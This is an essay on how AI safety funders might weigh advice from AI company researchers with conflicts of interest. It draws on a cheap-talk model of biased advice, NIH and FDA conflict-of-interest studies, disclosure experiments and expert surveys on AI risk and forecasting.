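1. The technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, and nobody has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe.
2. Ideally, governments would prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people understood it much better. Without such an agreement, some developers would carry on even if Anthropic stopped.
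3. Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a leading company can study the most capable models, set an example for its rivals and share credible evidence of danger.
4. Even if Anthropic does more harm than good, a particular employee can still do enough good to justify working there.
5. Carlsmith's background suits him to work on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have.

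The first step is the most credible because it doesn't make his new employer look good, and he had written about these dangers for years before joining. A funder can check whether his estimates have changed since he joined.

The third step is weaker. Carlsmith thinks the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic, but he admits that this comparison can mislead because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else. Some might be making other companies safer, or working for governments and nonprofits. He also distrusts arguments that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at great commercial cost.

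The evidence since then is mixed. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that safeguards against the theft of its models had delayed its most advanced training by more than a month. That is a sacrifice in a close race. But Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would slow frontier development only together with the rest of the industry.

The fourth step is true of some people, but almost anyone with a job offer would find it convenient to believe. Carlsmith accepts that employees should by default expect to strengthen whatever their organisation is doing, good or bad. To justify an exception, they have to estimate the value of their own work, and few people can do that impartially. He takes seriously the objection that most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case his own work on better instructions would not help much.

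He did take precautions. He can publish freely in his own name and needs Anthropic's approval only when writing about his work there. He meant to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave, and to stay in touch with people who see AI differently. He also said he would quit if he concluded that joining had been a mistake.

But he set no conditions in advance for reaching that conclusion, and a condition written down before joining would have been harder to explain away later. One commenter asked what would make it right for Anthropic to leave the race, and quoted Karnofsky, who had declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop. Karnofsky's reason was that the decision depends on whether a pause would persuade governments and rivals to act. That reasoning is sensible, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of people whose friends and savings are at the company.

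Carlsmith also decided to accept equity for now. A critic thought anyone assessing Claude's constitution should not stand to lose a fortune if the assessment went badly. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but he also cared about what the money could do for charity, his family and his own freedom. Another commenter thought owning no shares would make him more credible to outsiders, but owning some might make him more persuasive inside Anthropic because he could tell colleagues that he, too, could lose money.

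A funder therefore has little reason to discount Carlsmith's view of the danger because of his job. But it makes sense to also ask other people whether safety researchers should join Anthropic, preferably including some who turned down an offer.

### Employees who oppose their leaders

In the 2026 midterm elections, company researchers could oppose their bosses by donating to rival political groups. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The super PAC opposed Alex Bores, a New York congressional candidate who had co-written a state AI safety law. Seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group set up partly to counter Brockman's, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026).

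One of the seven, the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of this and the same amount to another group that supported Bores. He said that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that held companies accountable. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave Bores a total of $86,000 directly, and 17 who gave $93,000 to Scott Wiener, a Californian candidate who also favours stricter AI rules.

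Employees also pressed Brockman inside the company. At a meeting in May, they questioned OpenAI's head of global affairs about Leading the Future. Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that by the start of October Brockman had told staff he had no plans to give the group a second $25 million, which he called "so much of a distraction". Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, credits the staff with changing his mind.

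This is good evidence that some OpenAI researchers will oppose a powerful boss in public, under their own names. But they were not necessarily opposing company policy. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that Brockman was acting in a personal capacity, that employees were free to donate as they liked, and that it supported thoughtful regulation. The donors were also a small minority of the staff, and the others may have agreed with Brockman, disliked political donations or worried about their careers.

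Anthropic's employees gave more, but their donations are weaker evidence of independence. They had made 302 donations worth over $880,000 by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, which works out at around 70 donors. Many supported the same candidates as the OpenAI dissenters, but they were agreeing with their chief executive. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a group that also backed Bores through an affiliate, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). An Anthropic researcher who gave to Bores may have been as sincere as one at OpenAI, but took less risk.

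Some employees have gone further than either company's leaders. Several people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Carlsmith had not signed when he announced his move, because he was unsure how much public support to require. The employees who signed were asking governments to forbid what their employers are trying to build, and such a ban would probably make their own shares worth much less.

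## How much advice from an interested expert is worth

Company researchers know more than outsiders about many questions, but they may want funders to reach particular conclusions. Whether a funder should prefer them to neutral advisers who know less depends on how much more they know and how biased they are. Economists have a simple model of this trade-off, and researchers in medicine and psychology have measured parts of it.

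### A model of biased advice

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed expert and a decision maker who must act on the expert's report. The expert can say anything, and the decision maker knows that their aims differ somewhat. Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert will in effect reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later corrected mistakes in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

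Suppose a funder wants to estimate a risk that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A company researcher knows the true value and wants the funder's estimate to be 0.1 too low, perhaps because alarm would lead to regulation. The funder knows this. Both measure a miss by its square, so a miss twice as large is four times as bad. Without advice, the funder's best estimate is 0.5, and the expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

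The funder can't simply add 0.1 to the number the researcher reports. A researcher who expected this would report a number 0.2 too low, the funder would then want to add 0.2, and so on until the funder could learn nothing from the reports.

A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the researcher says only "low" or "high", where "low" means that the risk is below some cut-off t. A funder who hears "low" will choose the middle of the lower range, t/2, and one who hears "high" will choose (1 + t)/2. For the researcher to have no reason to lie, both estimates must suit the researcher equally well when the risk is exactly t. At that point the researcher wants an estimate of t − 0.1, so this must lie halfway between the two:

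t − 0.1 = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2] = t/2 + ¼

This gives t = 0.7. The funder therefore estimates the risk at 0.35 after hearing "low" and 0.85 after hearing "high". If the true risk is 0.65, the researcher wants the funder to believe 0.55 and says "low", because 0.35 is closer to that than 0.85 is. If the true risk is 0.75, the researcher wants the funder to believe 0.65 and says "high", even though the funder will then overestimate the risk, because 0.35 would be further from 0.65.

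If the funder guesses the middle of a range of width w, the expected squared error is w²/12. The risk falls in that range with probability w, so the range adds w³/12 to the total. With widths of 0.7 and 0.3, the total is (0.343 + 0.027)/12, or 0.031. The biased researcher's advice removes about 63% of the funder's error.

With more messages, the same reasoning applies at every cut-off, so each range is shorter than the one below it by four times the bias. At a bias of 0.1, three ranges would need widths of 0.733, 0.333 and −0.067, which is impossible, so at most two messages can be credible. At a bias of 0.05, three ranges fit, with widths of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133, and the error falls to 0.016. At a bias of 0.25, the second of two ranges would have zero width, so the funder learns nothing by asking.

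Suppose the funder could instead ask an unbiased outsider who can tell only whether the risk is in the lower or upper half of the scale. That leaves an error of 2 × 0.5³/12, or 0.021.

| Adviser | What the funder learns | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Insider with a bias of 0.05 | Which of three ranges the risk is in | 0.016 |
| Unbiased outsider | Which half the risk is in | 0.021 |
| Insider with a bias of 0.1 | Whether the risk is above 0.7 | 0.031 |
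| Insider with a bias of 0.2 | Whether the risk is above 0.9 | 0.061 |
| Insider with a bias of 0.25 or more | Nothing | 0.083 |
| Nobody | Nothing | 0.083 |

The insider is more useful than the outsider at a bias of 0.05 and less useful at 0.1. With three messages and a bias of b, the insider's error is 1/108 + 8b²/3, which equals the outsider's error when b is about 0.066. So an insider who knows the exact answer can be less useful than an outsider with very crude knowledge, even if the insider's bias is less than a tenth of the scale.

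In this model, the funder's estimates average 0.5, just as the true risk does, so the bias only makes them less precise. This loss of precision also hurts the researcher, which gives a mildly biased adviser a selfish reason to show evidence. At a bias of 0.1, the expected squared distance between the funder's estimate and the one the researcher wants is 0.041, but it would be 0.01 if the researcher could prove the exact truth.

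The funder would do better still by promising to adopt any number the researcher chose. The researcher would then choose the true risk minus 0.1, and the funder's squared error would be about 0.01. That is half the outsider's error and a third of the error left by ordinary advice from the same researcher. This supports letting company researchers direct their own budgets, as Manifund does. But the promise must be binding, because a funder who sees the number will be tempted to add 0.1. The funder must also judge the bias correctly. At a bias of 0.4, adopting the researcher's number would be worse than asking nobody.

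### Where the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the funder knows the size and direction of the researcher's bias. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation on conflicts of interest, points out that Sobel and Crawford did not analyse a decision maker who is unsure of the bias. With company researchers, even the direction is unclear, since a high estimate of risk can also suit a company. A funder who assumes an estimate is too low and adds 0.1 doubles the error if the estimate was already 0.1 too high.

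The model also assumes that the researcher knows the true answer. That is roughly right for many technical questions about projects, where company researchers also tend to have less reason to mislead. But nobody knows the probability of a catastrophe, so the model gives less reason to prefer their advice on how large the overall danger is.

Another assumption is that the researcher can lie without penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Sobel and Crawford's approach with a second family of models, in which experts can withhold information but not lie. In those models, if a researcher could easily show reassuring test results and doesn't, the funder should suspect that the results are bad. But company researchers have often signed confidentiality agreements, so a funder can infer much less from their silence.

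Many real conversations are somewhere between these extremes. A researcher who makes a false technical claim to a grantmaker may lose the respect of colleagues who hear about it. Kartik (2004), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studied experts who can talk freely but can also send messages that they have some reason not to falsify. As that reason weakens, the outcome approaches Sobel and Crawford's. Vague statements about risk are probably the safest to slant, since hardly anyone can show that they were wrong.

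Perhaps most importantly, the researcher in the model misleads the funder on purpose. Cain cites considerable research suggesting that conflicts of interest more often bias people without their knowledge. Someone who sincerely believes the risk is 0.1 lower than it is will report that belief, and won't lower the number further to offset the funder's correction. The squared error is then 0.01 if the funder takes the number at face value, and zero if the funder knows the bias and adds it back. The outsider's advantage at a bias of 0.1 therefore depends on the insider misleading the funder deliberately, which many company researchers probably don't do.

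### Asking more people

Asking ten company researchers rather than a single researcher helps a funder less than one might expect, even if all ten are sincere.

Suppose ten AI company researchers each estimate a risk in percentage points. Their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points, and they share a bias of 10 points, perhaps because they work in the same place and talk to the same people. One researcher's expected squared error is the standard deviation squared plus the bias squared, or 25 + 100 = 125. Averaging all ten estimates divides the random part by ten but leaves the bias unchanged, so the expected squared error only falls to 2.5 + 100 = 102.5.

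Now suppose outsiders know less, so their estimates have a spread of 15 points, but they have no shared bias and make independent errors. One outsider has a mean squared error of 225, much worse than one insider's, but the average of ten outsiders has a mean squared error of only 22.5.

| Number of people asked | Squared error, insiders | Squared error, outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 225 |
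| 3 | 108.3 | 75 |
| 10 | 102.5 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 100.25 | 2.25 |

Three outsiders are better than any number of insiders, but this depends heavily on the outsiders' errors being independent. Academics who read the same papers and attend the same conferences will make some of the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two outsiders' errors is 0.4, the error for ten of them is 225 × (0.4 + 0.6/10), or 103.5, which is slightly worse than for ten insiders. A funder should therefore look for outsiders from different fields and schools of thought, not just people without company salaries.

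Experts can also lose their independence after the funder has chosen them. In the experiments in *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, 369 evaluators from seven universities judged 97 projects competing for more than $300,000. After scoring a project, evaluators saw other people's scores and could change their own. They were more likely to lower a score after seeing lower ones than to raise it after seeing higher ones. Whether the other evaluators worked in a similar field made no measurable difference.

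This suggests that discussion can make a panel's views harsher as well as more alike. AI safety funders sometimes make one another more generous instead, as when Hubinger's endorsement led two other Manifund regrantors to add money for Timaeus. A funder who wants ten independent opinions therefore has to collect them before the advisers talk to each other.

Company researchers can still improve the average if the funder gives them the right weight. With ten insiders and ten outsiders whose errors are independent, the best weights are 18% for the insiders' average and 82% for the outsiders', which cuts the error from 22.5 with outsiders alone to about 18.5. Equal weights would raise it to 31.3, which is worse than ignoring the insiders.

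Measuring the insiders' bias would help much more. If the funder knew their estimates were 10 points too low, it could add 10 points to a single insider's estimate and have an error of 25, almost as good as with ten independent outsiders. The funder could look for bias by asking for forecasts it can check, such as how well next year's models will do on a certain test. But someone who is unbiased about test scores could still be biased about the chance of a catastrophe.

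These numbers are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the bias that company researchers share on AI risk. Surveys can show whether these researchers disagree with other experts, but not which group is wrong.

### Grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, also has to choose between informed and neutral judges. Committees of working scientists score its grant applications, and it generally funds them in order of score. The reviewers who best understand an application often work on the same subject as the applicant, and may want that subject to get more money.

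*Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017) measured both effects. An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), described the methods and early results and linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that judged them. Li treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

Reviewers tend to cite good scientists, who deserve more grants anyway, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Li instead used the difference between each committee's permanent members, who serve four-year terms, and its temporary ones. The two groups have similar scientific qualifications, but permanent members have more influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. If applicants cited by more permanent members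 did better, the likely reason was those members' influence, not the quality of the applicants' work.

She also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists who apply for these large grants have often nearly finished the research and publish it even if the NIH turns them down. Li matched the titles of applications to papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them, and measured quality by publications and later citations.

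In the draft, each additional permanent reviewer from an applicant's area raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as an increase in quality of a quarter of a standard deviation. The reviewers were therefore biased towards their own areas, but they were also better at recognising good work there. The correlation Li used to measure this ability was more than 50% higher for applicants who shared an area with at least one permanent reviewer.

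The benefits of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Li estimated in the draft that if committees had treated these applicants like any others, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives the loss as around 3%. In the published abstract, Li describes the benefits as only "weakly" dominating the harm, so a somewhat stronger bias could have reversed the result.

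Li explained why with a version of Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a reviewer gets a private benefit when the committee funds work in the reviewer's own area. If the benefit is small, the reviewer recommends a few projects that aren't quite good enough, but the advice is still useful. If the benefit is large enough, the committee can no longer learn anything from a recommendation and should ignore it.

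The NIH reviewers' bias was professional, like that of the four advisers who reviewed MIRI's research while promoting a different agenda. Li's result suggests that Open Philanthropy was right to consult such people about the quality of technical work. It is weaker evidence for consulting someone with millions of dollars in company shares, because Li measured closeness of research interests, not financial interests.

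The NIH also reduces the effect of each reviewer's bias by having the whole committee vote. A committee typically has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones. An AI safety grantmaker who relies on one phone call to a company researcher has no other reviewers to offset that researcher's bias.

Li's estimate also leaves out the long-term effects of bias on who applies. She told the American Economic Association that a "clubby" field may put off students from minorities or rural institutions. In Love's *When the Experts Are Biased*, Li also suggests that scientists who expect reviewers to be biased against them may put less effort into their research and applications. Something similar could happen in AI safety if people with ideas unpopular inside the companies decide that applying is pointless. A funder then couldn't tell from the applications it received what it was missing.

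### Votes on new drugs

Financial ties are easier to study in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists to vote on whether it should approve new drugs, and some members have done paid work for or invested in the companies concerned.

In a 2014 study of many years of these votes, the health economist Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members whose only financial ties were to the drug's maker were more likely to vote in its favour. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. Their interests may have cancelled out, or they may have been sought-after specialists who didn't depend on any one company.

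When a question pits one AI company against another, such as whether Anthropic's safety methods are better than OpenAI's, an AI safety funder could reasonably prefer an academic who has worked with both over someone with shares in one of them. But ties to several AI companies don't cancel out when the question is whether AI in general is dangerous, or whether governments should slow it down, because all the companies might lose from the same answer.

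Advisers can also have conflicts of interest through the organisations they belong to. FDA committees include patient and consumer representatives, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that drug companies help to fund. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) write in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientists. (Kanter is the researcher cited earlier under a longer name.) An AI safety funder could make the same mistake by counting a nonprofit's staff as neutral without asking who funds it.

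Removing conflicted advisers doesn't remove the biases of the people who decide. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) found that the FDA usually followed its committees' advice between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side favouring approval. It consulted committees less often over time, and when it approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually didn't ask a committee again first. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review that covers this study, suggests that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks outside advice.

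The way a decision maker chooses when to ask, and whom, can therefore matter as much as the advisers' own interests.

Nobody could repeat Pham-Kanter's study for AI safety grants today. She relied on the FDA's public records of its committee members' names, financial ties and votes. AI safety funders rarely publish even the names of the people they consult.

### Experiments on disclosure

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave the people who hear the advice worse off. Disclosure is the most common response to such conflicts, and is meant to help listeners discount the advice by about the right amount.

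Cain's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. Some of the 147 participating students at Carnegie Mellon University were estimators, who judged the value of six jars of coins. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Other students were advisers, who examined the jars closely and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators always earned more for being accurate. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate, but two other groups earned more when the estimators guessed too high. In one of these two groups, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed the conflict to the estimator.

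The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested $16.48, those with an undisclosed conflict suggested $20.16, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $24.16. Disclosure more than doubled the gap between the advisers' suggestions and their own private estimates, from $3.32 to $7.10. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

This experiment was flawed because students tended to underestimate the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain and his colleagues therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses near the university. Advisers had extra information, such as tax valuations and the prices of similar houses, and each estimator kept the same adviser throughout. Advisers who had to disclose a conflict did so in their own handwriting. The houses had sold for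 about $190,000 on average.

| Average per house | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from a high estimate, undisclosed | Adviser gains from a high estimate, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $202,978 | $203,205 | $203,939 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $204,331 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Estimator's estimate | $202,529 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

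Estimators became more suspicious after a disclosure and discounted the advisers' suggestions by about $14,000 more than they did without one, but the advisers had raised those suggestions by about $20,000 more. The resulting rise in the estimates was not statistically significant, but the fall in the estimators' earnings was.

Cain and his colleagues proposed two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the listener to discount what they say. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, an effect the researchers call moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examines both explanations in further experiments.

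People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them an answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students learned that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high or too low. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

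Trained experts may be no better at allowing for conflicts of interest. In a field experiment published in 2019, peer reviewers at a scientific journal rated papers no differently when they knew about the authors' conflicts of interest. A grantmaker who hears a company researcher put some risk at 2% may likewise keep their own estimate close to 2%, even after learning that the researcher owns shares in the company.

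A later direct replication of the house-price experiment again found that advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose. It found little or no sign that estimators became less accurate or discounted the advice more, but its data combined with the original results still showed that disclosure cost estimators money.

Other experiments have found that disclosure can improve advice. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reminds advisers of how they think people in their position should behave. This reduces bias if they think clients come first, and increases it if they think everyone is expected to look after themselves.

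Company researchers who advise AI safety funders may well see this as a public service, in which case disclosure should make them more careful. But no professional code like a doctor's requires them to put the funder first, and they owe a duty to their employer.

Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, doubt the more favourable results. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, advisers are often biased without realising it, and listeners don't know what to correct for.

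This argument also limits how far the original experiments apply to funders. The house-price advisers made nearly the same private estimates whether or not they had a conflict, so they knew they were exaggerating. A company researcher who sincerely underrates a danger isn't deliberately exaggerating, so disclosure can't relieve guilt about exaggerating or lead the researcher to do it more. Disclosure is therefore less likely to backfire with this researcher than with a student paid to mislead. It may also do little good, because the researcher will keep giving the same advice and the funder still won't know how much to discount it.

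Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) reports three experiments with medical scenarios and a field experiment with real money. After a disclosure, people trusted the advice less, but they also worried that rejecting it would look like an accusation of dishonesty. This pressure could be strong in AI safety, where the adviser may be the grantmaker's friend or former boss. The grantmaker would find it easier to reject the advice if the adviser never learned the funder's decision.

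Competition between advisers may work better than disclosure in some markets. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy (2020) repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. According to a summary of their work, mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But company researchers don't usually compete to advise funders. They already have well-paid jobs, and many give advice as a favour, so losing a funder's trust may do them little harm.

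Cain thinks disclosure should help people who know how much to discount the advice, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers. A large AI safety funder could learn how much to discount advice about projects by comparing what each adviser said with how the projects turned out. This would probably take many cases. In both of Cain's experiments, telling people the true values in later rounds did not noticeably protect them, though there were only a few rounds. With catastrophic risk, there are no results to learn from, so if an adviser discloses $40 million in Anthropic shares, the funder still won't know whether to raise or lower the adviser's estimate of the risk.

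## Whether company, academic and independent experts judge AI risk differently

Several teams have asked company staff and outside experts the same questions about AI. They have found no large, consistent gap between the two groups' answers, but most teams reached so few company staff that they could easily have missed one.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked most directly about danger. It used the Delphi method, in which researchers repeat a survey after showing participants the group's answers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel that the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed regularly since mid-2025. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about economic growth and jobs in the United States and received money from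 Open Philanthropy.

| Study | Experts | Company staff among them | Response | Comparison by employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 | 9 from leading AI companies | 20% of 826 tracked invitations | None |
| Murphy and colleagues | 339 | 76 from industry, 20 of them at five leading AI companies | 277 answered the second survey | Industry against other professions |
| Karger and colleagues | 121 | 27 | About 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted | Mostly pools company staff with policy researchers |

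### The Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. Participants came from 37 countries and needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI risk or governance. From a list of 24 risks, they selected the ones they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The worst level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to, for example, democracy.

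Participants, on average, saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities (95% confidence interval: 16.9% to 26.4%). Participants thought pragmatic precautions would cut this to 12%. They also thought that developers of general-purpose AI and public authorities bore most of the responsibility for dealing with the risks.

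Company staff have an obvious stake in that last question, but Saeri and colleagues published no results by employer for any question. Readers would have learned little from a breakdown, because between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and a typical risk would have had ratings from about one to five of the nine company staff.

The five core researchers declared no competing interests, and nobody with such interests helped with the design or analysis. Some participants worked for organisations with a commercial or policy interest in AI, but they answered anonymously and the researchers reported only group results. Anonymity makes it easier for participants to disagree with an employer, but reporting only group results makes it harder for readers to check whether company staff answered differently. Any bias among company staff probably had little effect on the averages. If they made up the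 same share of the people rating a risk as they did of the whole sample, and all of them put that risk 20 percentage points too low, the average would have fallen by less than one point.

Recruitment probably distorted the results more than company interests did. Some participants nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these people may worry about AI more than other experts do. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, partly because those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. Recruitment and wording can therefore change an estimate by far more than any difference these surveys have found between employers.

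### Industry against other professions

Results from the LEAP panel give little support to the common assumption that AI company employees expect faster progress than economists do. In the first three surveys, the institute compared industry professionals, computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, two groups at a time, on each question about the pace of AI progress. The groups differed significantly in 32 of 408 comparisons, or 7.8%.

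Chance alone would produce about 20 differences significant at the 5% level, so the 32 found may reflect some real disagreement. It is hard to be sure because the same people answered every question, so the comparisons aren't independent. The questions were also mostly about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it, and experts can agree on all of that and still disagree about the danger.

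The industry group isn't a good stand-in for company researchers either. Only 20 of its 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and the institute grouped them with the other 56 in its comparison.

LEAP's much-quoted 23% figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 also needs careful reading. It is the average expert's prediction of the share of panellists who would eventually say that this scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer, fitted best. The figure is easily mistaken for the probability of the scenario, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description after readers objected, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who privately gave rapid progress a 5% chance might still have answered 23%. Because all the experts were predicting the verdict of the same panel, their answers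 could hide disagreement between professions.

Karger and colleagues used similar wording for their scenarios. The larger gap they found between economists and "AI experts" was over the consequences of AI progress. If progress is rapid, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3%. But about half of these AI experts were policy researchers at think tanks and similar organizations, so working for a company can't explain the gap. Without any assumption about progress, the medians were 2.5% for economists and 3% for AI experts. Karger and colleagues concluded that people disagreed much more within groups than between them.

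A rough calculation shows how large a gap such a survey could miss. Half of the AI experts gave slow progress a probability between 16.5% and 60%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 32 percentage points. If economists' answers varied as much, the 95% margin of error on the difference between the average of 27 company staff and the average of 69 economists would be:

1.96 × 32 × √(1/27 + 1/69) ≈ 14 percentage points

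The survey might therefore well not detect a 10-point difference in confidence between company staff and economists, in either direction. With nine company staff and 263 others, as in the Delphi study, the margin of error would be about 21 points.

### Safety practices and limits on companies

An older survey, run by Jonas Schuett and colleagues in 2023, did compare respondents by employer. They asked 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society organisations whether developers should adopt each of 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. On average, company staff agreed more strongly than the academics and the people from civil society, though the difference was not statistically significant for any single practice. Almost everybody (98%) agreed that developers should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it.

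This is some evidence against the idea that company researchers dislike precautions. But Schuett's team picked leading experts on safety and governance, and those who worked at companies may have differed from most of their colleagues. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing with a practice in a survey. A company researcher can sincerely support outside audits and still advise a funder against paying for one that would embarrass their employer.

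Questions about limiting AI companies would be a harder test of whether the groups agree, because an employer's interests would probably matter more there than in forecasts of benchmark scores. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI. One of their top concerns was regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A funder should want to know who employs the respondents before relying on such a majority.

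### Who has forecast AI progress best

The main studies that score AI forecasts don't separate company researchers from academics. The closest comparison is between specialists of all kinds and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events, mostly political ones.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 169 specialists and superforecasters together for a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. They include four about how well AI would do on tests and in a competition:

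| What AI achieved | Probability from specialists | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

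Specialists and superforecasters both expected too little of AI, and the superforecasters were further off. The specialists may have done better only because they expect a lot from whatever they study, so this result is weak evidence that funders should trust people who know the technology. Climate specialists also expected more of their technology than the superforecasters did, but were further off. They forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all the resolved questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

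The institute also found that the correlations between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk were all close to zero. A company researcher's good record of forecasting benchmark results therefore gives a funder little reason to prefer that researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction.

In a more recent test, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Despite this concern, on the whole they did not overestimate progress. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, their median forecast for the best score on the mathematics test FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were 7 points too high on a programming test and 20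 points too low on a cybersecurity test. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Epoch AI compared these forecasters by when they expected such powerful AI, not by employer. Over that one year, those who expected it by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later.

It would have been more of an advantage in 2026, most clearly in mathematics. In December 2024, the median answer from over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, until about 2054. The LEAP panel was less pessimistic in *Wave 2* (2025). Its median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or help substantially, by 2030 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). AI seems to have solved one in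 September 2026, as Todd notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

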